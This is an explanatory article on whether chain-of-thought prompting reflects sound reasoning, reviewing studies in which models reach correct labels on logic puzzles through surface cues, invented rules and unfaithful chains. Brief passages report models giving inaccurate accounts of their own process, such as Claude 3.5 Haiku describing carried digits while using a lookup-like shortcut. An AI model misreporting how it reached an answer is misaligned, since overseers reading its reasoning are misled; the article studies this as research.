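# How chain-of-thought prompting can reach correct answers from surface cues without sound reasoning

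## What a correct answer can and cannot show about reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by putting worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt for the model to imitate. Each demonstration had a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, Google's PaLM 540B model scored 17.9% after plain question-and-answer examples and 56.9% after eight examples with reasoning.

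Chain-of-thought prompting can improve scores even without demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) raised an OpenAI model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7% by adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step". With eight demonstrations, the same model scored 48.7%. Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, companies have trained models to produce step-by-step text unprompted before answering, often at length. John Pavlus recounts this history in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

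Many tests of language models score the final answer and ignore the steps. This takes little effort, and it is reasonable where a right answer is hard to reach without good reasoning. But models can often reach one without it. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) read a sample of answers to logic puzzles that had the correct label, and found that only 28% came with a correct proof. The strength of a correct answer as evidence of sound reasoning therefore depends on how else the model could have reached it.

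### One small problem and two chains

Take a logic puzzle with two facts, two rules and a goal.

- Fact 1: Mira is tall.
- Fact 2: Mira is kind.
- Rule 1: If someone is tall, they are strong.
- Rule 2: If someone is strong and kind, they are brave.
- Goal: Mira is brave.

The facts and rules are the problem's conditions, which Kazemi and colleagues call the theory. The goal is the statement the model must prove or disprove. A hop is one application of a rule, and this puzzle needs two in sequence. The label is the final answer that the test scores. Here it is PROVED, but it would be DISPROVED if the conditions implied that Mira is not brave. Some tests add UNKNOWN for goals that the conditions neither prove nor disprove. In a multiple-choice test the label is an option letter, and in a word problem it is usually a number.

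A proof is a written derivation of the answer from the conditions. Here is one: Mira is tall, so by Rule 1 she is strong; she is strong and kind, so by Rule 2 she is brave; PROVED. Reasoning is sound, as it is here, when each step follows from the conditions or from earlier steps and the steps together establish the answer. Another chain reaches the same label by stating that Mira is kind and that kind people are brave, so Mira is brave. This reasoning is unsound because the conditions include no such rule about kind people, but a scorer who reads only the label gives it full marks. If Fact 1 is deleted, the correct label becomes UNKNOWN, because nothing now makes Mira strong, but the invented rule still leads to PROVED.

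A model might produce the bad chain because of a surface cue, which is a feature of the problem or prompt that predicts the label but does not justify it. For example, if most goals without the word "not" in a collection of puzzles happen to be provable, a model could guess PROVED for "Mira is brave" without using the rules and would probably be right. A shortcut is a way of reaching the answer that relies on such a cue, or on memory, instead of deriving it.

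Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the final answer is correct. Proof accuracy is the share of written proofs that a checker judges correct, and it depends on which answers are counted. If a model labels 80 of 100 puzzles correctly and gives sound proofs for 20 of those and none of the others, its proof accuracy is 20% of all answers but 25% of the correctly labelled ones. A false positive is a response with a correct final answer but a substantive error in the supporting reasoning.

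### Correctness, soundness and faithfulness

A careful reader can tell from the text whether the answer is right and whether the steps are sound. It is harder to tell whether the chain is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold.

A model can reason soundly and still be marked wrong because of how its answer is extracted. For example, a model might work out that 28 sweets fill 14 bags of two, through sound steps that determine its answer, and end with "28 sweets fill 14 bags". The scoring program that Kojima and colleagues used took the first number that fitted the expected format. A program like that would record 28 and mark the answer wrong.

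A chain of thought can be unsound and still accurately report how the model reached its answer. In Mira's case, the model may answer PROVED because it associates kindness with bravery. If so, the invented rule in its chain reflects the bad argument it actually used, which happens to reach the right label.

A proof can be valid without being faithful, meaning that its steps played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the prompt includes the words "the answer is PROVED", and the model would repeat this label whatever the conditions were. It could still give the right label and write out a perfect two-hop proof. Reading the proof would not reveal that the steps were irrelevant to the answer, so an investigator has to change the input and see what happens to the output, or look inside the network.

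Real cases often combine unsound reasoning with an unfaithful account of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. The model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without acknowledging the correction and reaches the right answer, 30. The chain is unsound because it contains a false step, and unfaithful because anyone who followed the written steps would get 33. Research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found a case where the stated method was valid but unfaithful. To add 36 and 59, the network combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the sum, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school, and left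 out the lookup.

Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful explanation: the reasoning is sound, each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, and the account omits nothing critical. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. For judging correct answers, it seems better to keep soundness and faithfulness separate, because a faithfully reported bad inference is what a reader of the chain hopes to catch.

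### How much guessing a score can hide

A simple model shows how far label accuracy can mislead. Suppose that a language model solves a share *s* of the problems soundly and always labels those correctly. It guesses on the rest, and a share *g* of the guesses come out right. Its label accuracy *A* is then

A = s + (1 − s)g, which rearranges to s = (A − g)/(1 − g).

Counting errors shows how the rearranged version works. At *A* = 0.80, the model gets 20 problems in 100 wrong, and every error is a failed guess. If it guesses at random between two labels, *g* is 0.50 and half of its guesses fail, so 20 errors imply 40 guesses and *s* = 0.60. If a surface cue raises *g* to 0.75, only a quarter of the guesses fail, so the same 20 errors imply 80 guesses and *s* drops to 0.20.

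| What a guess has to go on, when A = 0.80 | g | s | Share of correct labels with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer, no luck at all | 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Five options, blind guess | 0.20 | 0.75 | 94% |
| Two labels, blind guess | 0.50 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Two labels and a cue | 0.75 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Two labels and a slightly stronger cue | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

Examiners have long used the same correction on tests for people. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* describes *formula scoring*, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong one, where *n* is the number of options. This is the equation above with *g* = 1/n. The true-or-false version dates from 1920, and *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, reports frequent criticism of it ever since. The main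 complaint is that it assumes people either know the answer completely or guess blindly, when many have partial knowledge. It also treats every wrong answer as a guess.

Both complaints also apply to language models. The formula does not account for a chain with four valid hops and one invented rule, or for a sound derivation that ends in a slip. It also assumes one guess rate for all the unsolved problems, though cues may be weaker on the harder ones, and it does not measure faithfulness. The number of options gives only the rate for blind guessing, so researchers have to measure *g* for a real model. The values of *s* are therefore best used as a guide to how badly a score could mislead.

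The success rate of blind guessing is still the main reason why two-way labels are easier to get right without sound reasoning than open numerical answers. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's LaMDA model, prompted without reasoning, scored 2.6% on GSM8K, where the answer is a free number. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, it scored 23.5%, close to the 20% expected from blind guessing. A weaker cue is also enough when there are only two labels, because it only has to favor one over the other, while a cue to a free number has to pick out one value from a great many.

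Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains from the largest LaMDA model that led to correct GSM8K answers. They report in the main text that two were right by coincidence, but in the appendix they report only one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go indoors. The model computes 12 for each group and then answers 12, which is correct because the remaining third is also 12, but it never works out how many remain. They attribute the low count to GSM8K's open-ended answers and warn that accidental success was much more likely on multiple-choice and two-way questions. The sample is small, and this model solved only 14.3% of GSM8K, so the chains probably came from the easier problems. The explanation is still convincing, though a model that has memorized a problem could answer it correctly even in an open-ended format.

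### Where the worry came from

The concern that models can reach correct answers from surface cues predates chain-of-thought prompting. It developed in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The classifier could use patterns in the crowd workers' wording, such as "nobody" and "never" in contradictions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models treat shared words as a sign of entailment, using sentence pairs for which that cue gives the wrong answer. For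 example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that did well on a standard test mostly scored under 10% on such pairs, where chance was 50%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task that requires choosing which of two assumptions links a reason to a claim. The model BERT had reached 77% on this task, three points below untrained people, but it still reached 71% when shown only the two assumptions, without the reason or the claim. After Niven and Kao balanced the cues across the labels, its best score was 53%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in datasets that language models wrote.

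The SNLI figures allow a rough test of the formula. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 86.5%. If *g* is 0.34, the rate for always guessing the most common label, *s* is 0.79. If *g* is 0.67, the rate for the classifier that never saw the premise, *s* is 0.59. The retested model scored 72.7% on the examples that classifier got wrong, so the formula probably overcorrects. One reason is that the model also missed some examples it could have answered correctly from the cue, and the formula assumes no such errors. But 72.7% may overstate *s*, because a classifier that never sees the premise cannot detect cues such as words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

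### Why the question is still open

AI systems now prove major theorems, in some cases with a computer checking every line, and lucky guessing among labels cannot explain that. But a reader can check a proof directly, however the model produced it. In many other uses, the model supplies only an answer and a chain of thought whose connection to the answer is uncertain. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the extra text improves accuracy but is not necessarily faithful, and that much of it can be removed without loss. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the text helps them retrieve a plausible solution. His laboratory replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien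 Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismisses a well-known set of negative results from Apple as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains. Barez and colleagues are sceptics, but they report a counterargument that on hard enough problems a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing the steps, which would make the chain part of the computation. If so, a right answer to a long problem with many possible answers is much better evidence of reasoning than a right answer to a puzzle with only two.

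## Proofs checked by hand: the ProofWriter study

Kazemi and colleagues were testing LAMBADA, a method that makes a language model search backward from the goal to the facts, and they ran ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM 540B for comparison. Chain-of-thought prompting performed well on puzzles with only two possible labels, even when the proofs were long, so they read some of its proofs to find out why.

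The puzzles came from the ProofWriter dataset. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, 2020) describes a model that solves such puzzles by drawing one-hop inferences, adding each new conclusion to the conditions before drawing the next. A typical puzzle is like Mira's but longer, with perhaps a dozen facts and eight rules in stock English. Kazemi and colleagues ran one set of tests with all three labels (PROVED, DISPROVED and UNKNOWN) and left the UNKNOWN problems out of the other to match earlier work.

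ProofWriter comes in parts of increasing difficulty. The hardest, Depth-5, has problems that need up to five hops, though many need fewer. The demonstrations in the prompt for this part had proofs of at most three hops, so the model had no examples for problems that needed four or five.

On the two-label set, chain-of-thought accuracy did not fall substantially with proof depth. It should have fallen, because each additional hop is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time completes 90% of one-hop proofs but only 59% of five-hop proofs. If it guessed at random between the two labels on the rest, its label accuracy would be 95% on one-hop proofs and about 80% on five-hop proofs. The mixture of depths in each part would shrink that gap, but some decline should remain.

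### Fifty proofs

Kazemi and colleagues hand-checked the model's proofs for 50 problems, drawn at random from those it had labelled correctly in the two-label Depth-5 part. Fourteen proofs (28%) were correct. In 24 others (48%), the model had invented a fact or rule, usually a shortcut to the right label. The remaining 12 failed mainly because the model ignored part of a rule's condition or drew a conclusion that did not follow. LAMBADA's proofs, which they checked in a similar way, were mostly correct.

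Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for 14 in 50 is wide, from about 17% to 42%. The true figure could be well above 28%, but even at 42% most of the correct labels would lack a correct proof. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and another reader might have judged some of the proofs differently.

The paper includes four of the bad proofs, with puzzles short enough to solve by hand. One goal is "The bear likes the cow", which takes two steps to prove. The dog is young and blue, and anyone young and blue likes the bear, so the dog likes the bear. Another rule states that if someone is blue and likes the bear, then the bear likes the cow. PaLM skipped both steps, wrote that the facts state that the bear likes the cow, and correctly labeled the goal true. The facts include "The bear likes the dog" and "The bear needs the cow", but not "The bear likes the cow",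 so PaLM assumed what it had to prove.

In another example, PaLM reached the correct answer using an invented rule. The goal is "The bear does not see the squirrel". The bear sees the mouse, anyone who sees the mouse chases the bear, and anyone who chases the bear sees the squirrel. The correct proof therefore includes the odd step that the bear chases itself. PaLM instead wrote that the bear chases the mouse, then cited a rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel. That rule is neither given nor derivable. Because PaLM wrote "mouse" in place of "bear" in both steps, the two errors cancelled out and it correctly rejected the goal.

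The last two puzzles are even easier. "Charlie is not nice" can be disproved in one step, because Charlie is young and green, and young, green things are nice. PaLM instead applied a rule that nice, green things are white, using only the fact that Charlie is green. The rule also required Charlie to be nice, which was what PaLM had to determine. "Erin is not nice" can be disproved without any rule, because one of the given facts is that Erin is nice. PaLM quoted that fact, then inferred that Erin is quiet because she is rough, and presented this inference as the reason for rejecting the statement.

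None of the four printed failures comes from a long proof, but some are worse than others. The bear-and-cow chain contains essentially no reasoning, while Erin's chain states the decisive fact and gets only the final inference wrong. A count of correct proofs treats the two alike, so a model that wrote mostly the second kind would be much closer to sound reasoning than the 28% suggests. The large share of invented facts and rules makes it less likely that this model did so.

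### What could give the label away

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the model was exploiting correlations between the puzzles and their labels, and they looked for examples. Among problems that need at least one hop, 9.2% have a rule whose conclusion is identical to the goal. Of these, 98.9% are labeled PROVED. Such a rule does not establish the goal, because its conditions might not hold, but a model can use the match between the goal and the words after "then" to answer PROVED without checking those conditions. In several of these problems, including the bear-and-cow puzzle, PaLM cited the goal as a given fact.

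The other cue is the word "not". Goals that contain it are mostly DISPROVED, and goals without it are mostly PROVED. Logic partly explains this, because no fact or rule in the four printed puzzles contains "not", and conditions without it can never imply a negative statement such as "Charlie is not nice". Once the UNKNOWN problems are removed, every goal with "not" in such a puzzle must be DISPROVED, and every goal without it must be PROVED. A model could therefore label all four printed puzzles correctly by checking whether the goal contains "not". Exceptions are possible only in puzzles with "not" among their conditions.

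If the two labels are equally common, a model that answers PROVED whenever a rule's conclusion matches the goal, and guesses at random otherwise, gains 0.092 × (0.989 − 0.5), or about 4.5 percentage points, over chance. Its score of 54.5% is far too low to account for the results. If label accuracy was, say, 80%, and 28% of the correct labels had sound proofs, then the model solved about 22% of all problems soundly and must have labeled about 74% of the rest correctly without a sound proof. At a label accuracy of 70%, that figure would still be about 63%. Either the word "not" must explain many more of the correct labels than the matching rule does, or there must be other cues, such as the number of rules in the puzzle.

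Cues may also explain less than they seem to. Some of the unsound chains were nearly right, as in Erin's case, and would reach the correct label more often than a coin flip without any cue. The network might also compute some answers internally and then produce a poor explanation of them. A reader can't tell these possibilities apart from the proofs alone, because the 50 chains are unsound either way.

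One way to test whether the model relied on the word "not" would be to balance the labels, so that "not" appears equally often in PROVED and DISPROVED goals, and run the same prompts again. Kazemi and colleagues did not do this. They did rewrite the test problems with new names, adjectives, verbs and sentence templates, but they ran only LAMBADA on the result, and new vocabulary would still leave the "not" cue in place. They also suggest that chain-of-thought accuracy fluctuates across depths because the correlations are more visible in some sets of demonstrations than in others, but they did not test this either. The presence of cues and the bad proofs are together good circumstantial evidence that the model relied on cues, but they do not show which cue it used on any given problem, or how often.

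### Adding a third label

Putting the UNKNOWN problems back weakens the "not" cue considerably. If the conditions have no bearing on whether Charlie is tired, both "Charlie is tired" and "Charlie is not tired" are UNKNOWN, so "not" doesn't help predict the label. The matching-rule cue should weaken too, because a rule that ends in the goal but whose conditions fail will often leave the goal UNKNOWN. The two-label set excludes those problems, which is probably one reason 98.9% of the matches are PROVED.

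With three labels, chain-of-thought prompting did much worse against LAMBADA, whose accuracy on the Depth-5 part was 44% higher in relative terms. Losing the cue may not fully explain this gap, because the third label also introduces a new shortcut. The proof is the natural chain of thought for a PROVED or DISPROVED answer, but an UNKNOWN answer would need a survey of everything the conditions might imply. The demonstrations for UNKNOWN problems contained no such survey and simply stated that no combination of the facts and rules proves or disproves the goal. A model can copy that sentence without searching for a proof, and PaLM did lean toward UNKNOWN. Kazemi and colleagues checked no three-label proofs by hand, so it is unclear whether the correct answers there had better reasoning behind them.

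Another remedy is to keep two labels and require a justification that a program can check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this when it asks models to judge whether an algebraic proof is correct. About half of the proofs are correct, so a blind guess gets the verdict right about half the time. But guessing the verdict is of little use, because a model that accepts a proof must also explain why every step works, and a model that rejects one must identify the first incorrect step and the exact source of the error.

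### The same proofs, written backward

One experiment in the LAMBADA paper does separate label accuracy from proof accuracy. Kazemi and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations so the proofs ran from the goal back to the facts. In Mira's case, such a proof would begin with the claim that she is brave, followed by the requirement that she be strong and kind, and then any support for each.

Backward prompts gave similar label accuracy to forward ones, slightly lower with three labels and slightly higher with two. But when Kazemi and colleagues checked proofs from the two-label set, the backward ones were substantially worse. The model and the kind of problem were the same, so the correct labels did not depend on a correct written proof. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the model relied more on cues under the backward prompts. An equally simple explanation is that backward proofs were harder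 for PaLM to write, and it got its labels in much the same way under both prompts. In either case, label accuracy alone would not have shown that the proofs were worse.

### Splitting the task into parts

A model that reads the whole problem and writes the whole answer can connect a cue to a label. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) introduced a method at DeepMind that leaves much less room for this. One call to a language model selects a few facts and rules that look relevant to the goal. A second call sees only the selection and derives one new statement from it. The program adds the statement to the conditions and repeats the cycle. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method more than doubled the performance of plain prompting across ten logic tasks.

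The restriction on the selecting step matters most for the failures described above. In a follow-up, Creswell and Shanahan's *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), the selecting model can only pick statements already in the context, so it cannot make up a fact, which would prevent the bear-and-cow shortcut at that step. The inferring step can still make mistakes, such as concluding that Charlie is white because he is green, but without information about which label the mistake would favor.

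Selection-Inference works forward from the conditions, so it must choose among many combinations of facts and rules, and each new conclusion adds more. Kazemi and colleagues examined ProofWriter problems on which the method had missed an existing proof. Only 29% of the runs had no repeated inferences, and in 7% all five inferences were the same.

LAMBADA works backward from the goal, which in Mira's puzzle is "Mira is brave". It uses four modules, each a separate prompt to the language model.

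1. *Fact Check* looks for a fact that states the goal or its negation. There is none.
2. *Rule Selection* looks for rules whose conclusion concerns the goal. It finds Rule 2, under which strong and kind people are brave.
3. *Goal Decomposition* turns the rule's conditions into two new goals, "Mira is strong" and "Mira is kind".
4. The program runs the same procedure on each new goal. Fact Check finds that Mira is kind. For "Mira is strong" it finds nothing, so Rule Selection finds Rule 1, and the goal becomes "Mira is tall", which is a fact.
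5. *Sign Agreement* checks whether the rule and the goal point the same way. They do, so the answer is PROVED. For the goal "Mira is not brave" they would disagree, and the answer would be DISPROVED.

If several rules fit, the program tries the shortest first. If none of them works, or the search reaches a preset depth, it returns UNKNOWN. With Fact 1 deleted, LAMBADA should therefore return UNKNOWN, the correct label.

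Kazemi and colleagues describe the modules as impervious to correlations between the problem and its label. This is true of the design, since no module maps the whole problem to an answer, but the modules can still be unreliable. Rule Selection was the weakest module with PaLM 540B. With the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, accuracy dropped sharply on all four modules and was close to random guessing in some cases. The method also needs many model calls per problem, compared with one for chain-of-thought prompting, although it used 11.8 times fewer calls than Selection-Inference at Depth-5.

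LAMBADA and Selection-Inference can both return UNKNOWN, which is never correct on the two-label set, so Kazemi and colleagues counted it as DISPROVED. A search that finds nothing is therefore marked correct whenever the goal is false. Under this scoring, even a method built to produce proofs can get correct labels without them, so the three-label results are a better guide to what LAMBADA can do.

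It is less clear whether splitting the task still helps with stronger models. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Selection-Inference on FLD, a set of generated logic puzzles that need up to 19 steps. Compared with an instruction to think step by step, it raised the label accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, from 77.6% to 83.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 54.1% to 51.9%.

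### Newer models

PaLM 540B is long out of date, so the 28% should not be taken as an estimate for current systems. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the hand check. It tested ten models on 344 two-label ProofWriter problems from the five-hop test set. GPT-4o translated the models' chains into formal logic, and a theorem prover tested whether each step followed from the conditions and whether the valid steps together implied the answer. Models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 above all, wrote valid proofs more often than general models with similar label accuracy. On ProofWriter, though, even the reasoning models sometimes reached the correct label without a valid proof. In one printed case, GPT-3.5 gave the correct label for the goal "Fiona is not big" but proved instead that Anne is big. Models also tended to answer "false" when unsure, which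 often gives the correct label on a two-label test.

This check is more lenient than the one by Kazemi and colleagues. The prover tests whether a statement follows from the conditions, but does not check the reason the model gave for it. In that puzzle, "The bear likes the cow" follows from the conditions in two hops. A chain that simply asserted it would probably pass as a complete proof, because that one step is true and implies the goal. The method should therefore miss some of the worst shortcuts, which makes the invalid proofs it does find stronger evidence of unsound reasoning.

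Zhou and colleagues applied a much stricter test that required every step of a solution to be valid. Only 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 7.6% of GPT-4o's passed. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong labels, so they are not comparable with the 28%. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the steps, and its verdicts matched human readers' judgments on over 98% of 200 steps. At 98%, it would wrongly fail about a quarter of sound 15-step solutions, a substantial error but far too small to explain the low pass rates. The strictness of the test probably matters more, because a solution with one false start followed by a complete proof would fail.

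Models do not seem to write bad steps mainly because they are uncertain about the answer. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correct answers to a set of problems and asked them to find the faulty steps in given solutions. Having the answers made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also did not consistently improve the models' own written reasoning.

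Models can also reach correct answers through flawed steps on exam questions written in ordinary prose. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people grade the steps that ten models wrote for questions from law-school, business-school and civil-service tests. Of the chains with at least one flawed step, 47.3% still reached the correct answer. Pham, Le and Luu chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure applies to hard-to-grade reasoning and may be quite different for a random sample.

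Three other studies report enough to calculate what share of correct answers had reasoning that passed a check. *VeriCoT* (2025) translated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning chains on ProofWriter into logic and tested whether they were consistent with the problem. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on generated logic puzzles, excluding those labelled "Uncertain". One version earned full reward for a correct final answer in the required format, while the other also needed a formal prover to accept every step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers alone, but used puzzles designed to limit shortcuts.

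| Study and model | Correct answers | Correct answers whose reasoning passed | Share of correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriCoT*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 42.5% | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues, trained on answers | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues, trained on checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues, trained on answers | 88.4% | 79.0% | 89% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all problems, and the last column is comparable in form with the 28%, but the checks are very different. *VeriCoT* can fail a chain simply because it could not translate it, so 56% is better read as a minimum for sound reasoning than as an estimate. Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge the whole argument. Wang and colleagues used a program that extracts simple statements and a prover that tests them, and they counted an answer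 as supported if the model's earlier statements implied it. They regard the 11% that failed as an upper bound, because their program also rejects valid arguments by elimination and proofs with skipped steps.

The two answer-trained models were both small and rewarded for final answers, yet one mostly gave correct answers with faulty reasoning and the other mostly gave correct answers with good support. Different base models and different checks could explain some of this, but the puzzles also differed. Wang and colleagues offered four candidate conclusions, each with its own long chain of facts and rules, and broke three of the chains by removing or altering a single condition. The wrong options looked almost exactly like the right one, so the dependable way to tell them apart was to follow the chains.

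## Why the conditions of a logic problem give away its answer

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that the facts and rules of a logic problem carry information about its answer whatever process produced them, so more careful dataset design would not be enough to remove cues like those in ProofWriter. They trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles and then tested it on puzzles from a different generator. BERT gave only a label, with no chain of thought, so the experiments show that such cues exist and that a model can learn them, but not that a model uses them when it writes out its reasoning.

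### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues called their class of puzzles SimpleLogic. Each puzzle describes one person, Alice, with adjectives from a list of 150. A fact applies one adjective to her, and the goal is a single adjective to test. A rule has one to three adjectives before "then", called premises, and one after it, called the conclusion. A puzzle has between 5 and 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and a depth of at most six hops. The label is True if the conditions prove the goal and False otherwise. No puzzle contains "not", so False corresponds to ProofWriter's UNKNOWN, not to its DISPROVED. Mira's puzzle meets every requirement except the minimum size, because it has only four adjectives.

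The sentences follow a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer, so the only difficulty is the logic. A short procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises all hold, and repeats until it derives the goal or nothing new follows. In Mira's case, the first round adds "strong" and the second adds "brave".

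BERT can carry out this procedure, as Zhang and colleagues proved by working out suitable parameters by hand. In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a record with three slots for premises and one for the conclusion, and fills any spare premise slot with a dummy that is always true. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. It looks up every premise among the known conclusions and gives it a value of at least 0.8 if it holds and at most 0.2 if it does not. It then adds the three values and accepts the rule's conclusion if the total reaches 2.4. The total always reaches 2.4 when all three premises hold and is at most 2.2 when any of them does not, so a rule never applies too early. A network with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 hops this way. The 12-layer version solved every puzzle of up to ten hops.

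### Two ways to generate the same puzzles

Drawing uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic puzzles would give almost no variety, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods.

The rule-first method, called Rule-Priority, picks how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, then fills in the facts and rules and picks a goal, all at random. Forward chaining then determines the label.

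The label-first method, or Label-Priority, arranges the adjectives in layers and marks each one True or False at random before it creates any rules. Each adjective after the first layer then gets a rule whose premises come from the previous layer and have the same mark as that adjective. The generator then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a False adjective from premises that are all True. The True adjectives in the first layer become the facts.

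Both methods can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, and forward chaining solves them all. A model that had learned forward chaining from one method's puzzles should therefore do equally well on the other's. Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 puzzles per method at each depth from zero to six hops and trained BERT on most of them. They also trained it on a mixture of both methods' puzzles and tested that model on a variant of the label-first method that gives goals more alternative proofs. The table shows label accuracy in percent.

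| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
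| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect on the kind of puzzle it had trained on but sometimes little better than chance on the other kind. The model trained on rule-first puzzles fell to 57.3% accuracy on six-hop label-first puzzles, and the model trained on label-first puzzles fell to 53.0% on rule-first puzzles that needed only two hops. Training on both kinds did not help with the variant.

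The label-first model did worst on two-hop rule-first puzzles and then recovered to 69.2% at six hops. Cues that happen to carry over better at some depths than at others explain this more naturally than reasoning errors, which would accumulate and lower the score with each extra hop. Because such errors also lower scores, a falling score would not by itself prove that a model relies on cues.

### Why more rules make a provable goal likelier

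Zhang and colleagues studied the number of rules more closely than any other cue. This cue comes from a property of logic called monotonicity of entailment, which means that adding conditions never makes a provable statement unprovable. Once Mira's four conditions prove that she is brave, a fifth cannot undo this, because the old proof still works. But an extra rule can complete a proof that was missing a step. Adding rules can therefore change a label from False to True but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules should tend to have more provable goals.

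In the rule-first data, puzzles with more rules are more likely to have provable goals. The goal is provable in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of puzzles with 80. A model could therefore label more than nine in ten of the 80-rule puzzles correctly by counting the rules without reading them. The share of provable goals also rises with the number of rules in label-first and uniformly drawn puzzles, but it follows a different curve in each. A model that learned the curve for one kind of puzzle would misjudge another kind. Zhang and colleagues explain the failures in the table this way.

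They conclude that the cue is inherent in logical reasoning and will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid it. This is slightly too strong, because monotonicity describes what happens when someone adds a rule to a given puzzle, while comparisons between puzzles also depend on how the generator picks its rules and goals. The argument also concerns whether a goal is provable or unprovable, so it does not fully apply to the ProofWriter puzzles with two labels, PROVED and DISPROVED. In those puzzles, extra rules make it easier to prove both the goal and its negation, so monotonicity does not make one label more likely than the other. The number of rules is therefore a less likely explanation for PaLM's correct labels than it first seems, though it could help a model recognize UNKNOWN.

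### The branching factor and other cues

Other cues are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues define the branching factor of a puzzle as the average number of adjectives in its conditions, where a fact counts as one adjective:

branching factor = (number of facts + total adjectives in the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

Mira's puzzle has two facts, a rule with two adjectives and a rule with three, so its branching factor is (2 + 5)/(2 + 2) = 1.75. A higher branching factor should make the goal less likely to be provable because every extra premise must also hold, whereas more rules should make it more likely. If each premise held half the time, independently of the others, a rule with one premise would apply 50% of the time and a rule with three only 12.5%. Facts lower the branching factor and also give a proof more to start from. In the rule-first data, the share of provable goals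 did fall as the branching factor rose.

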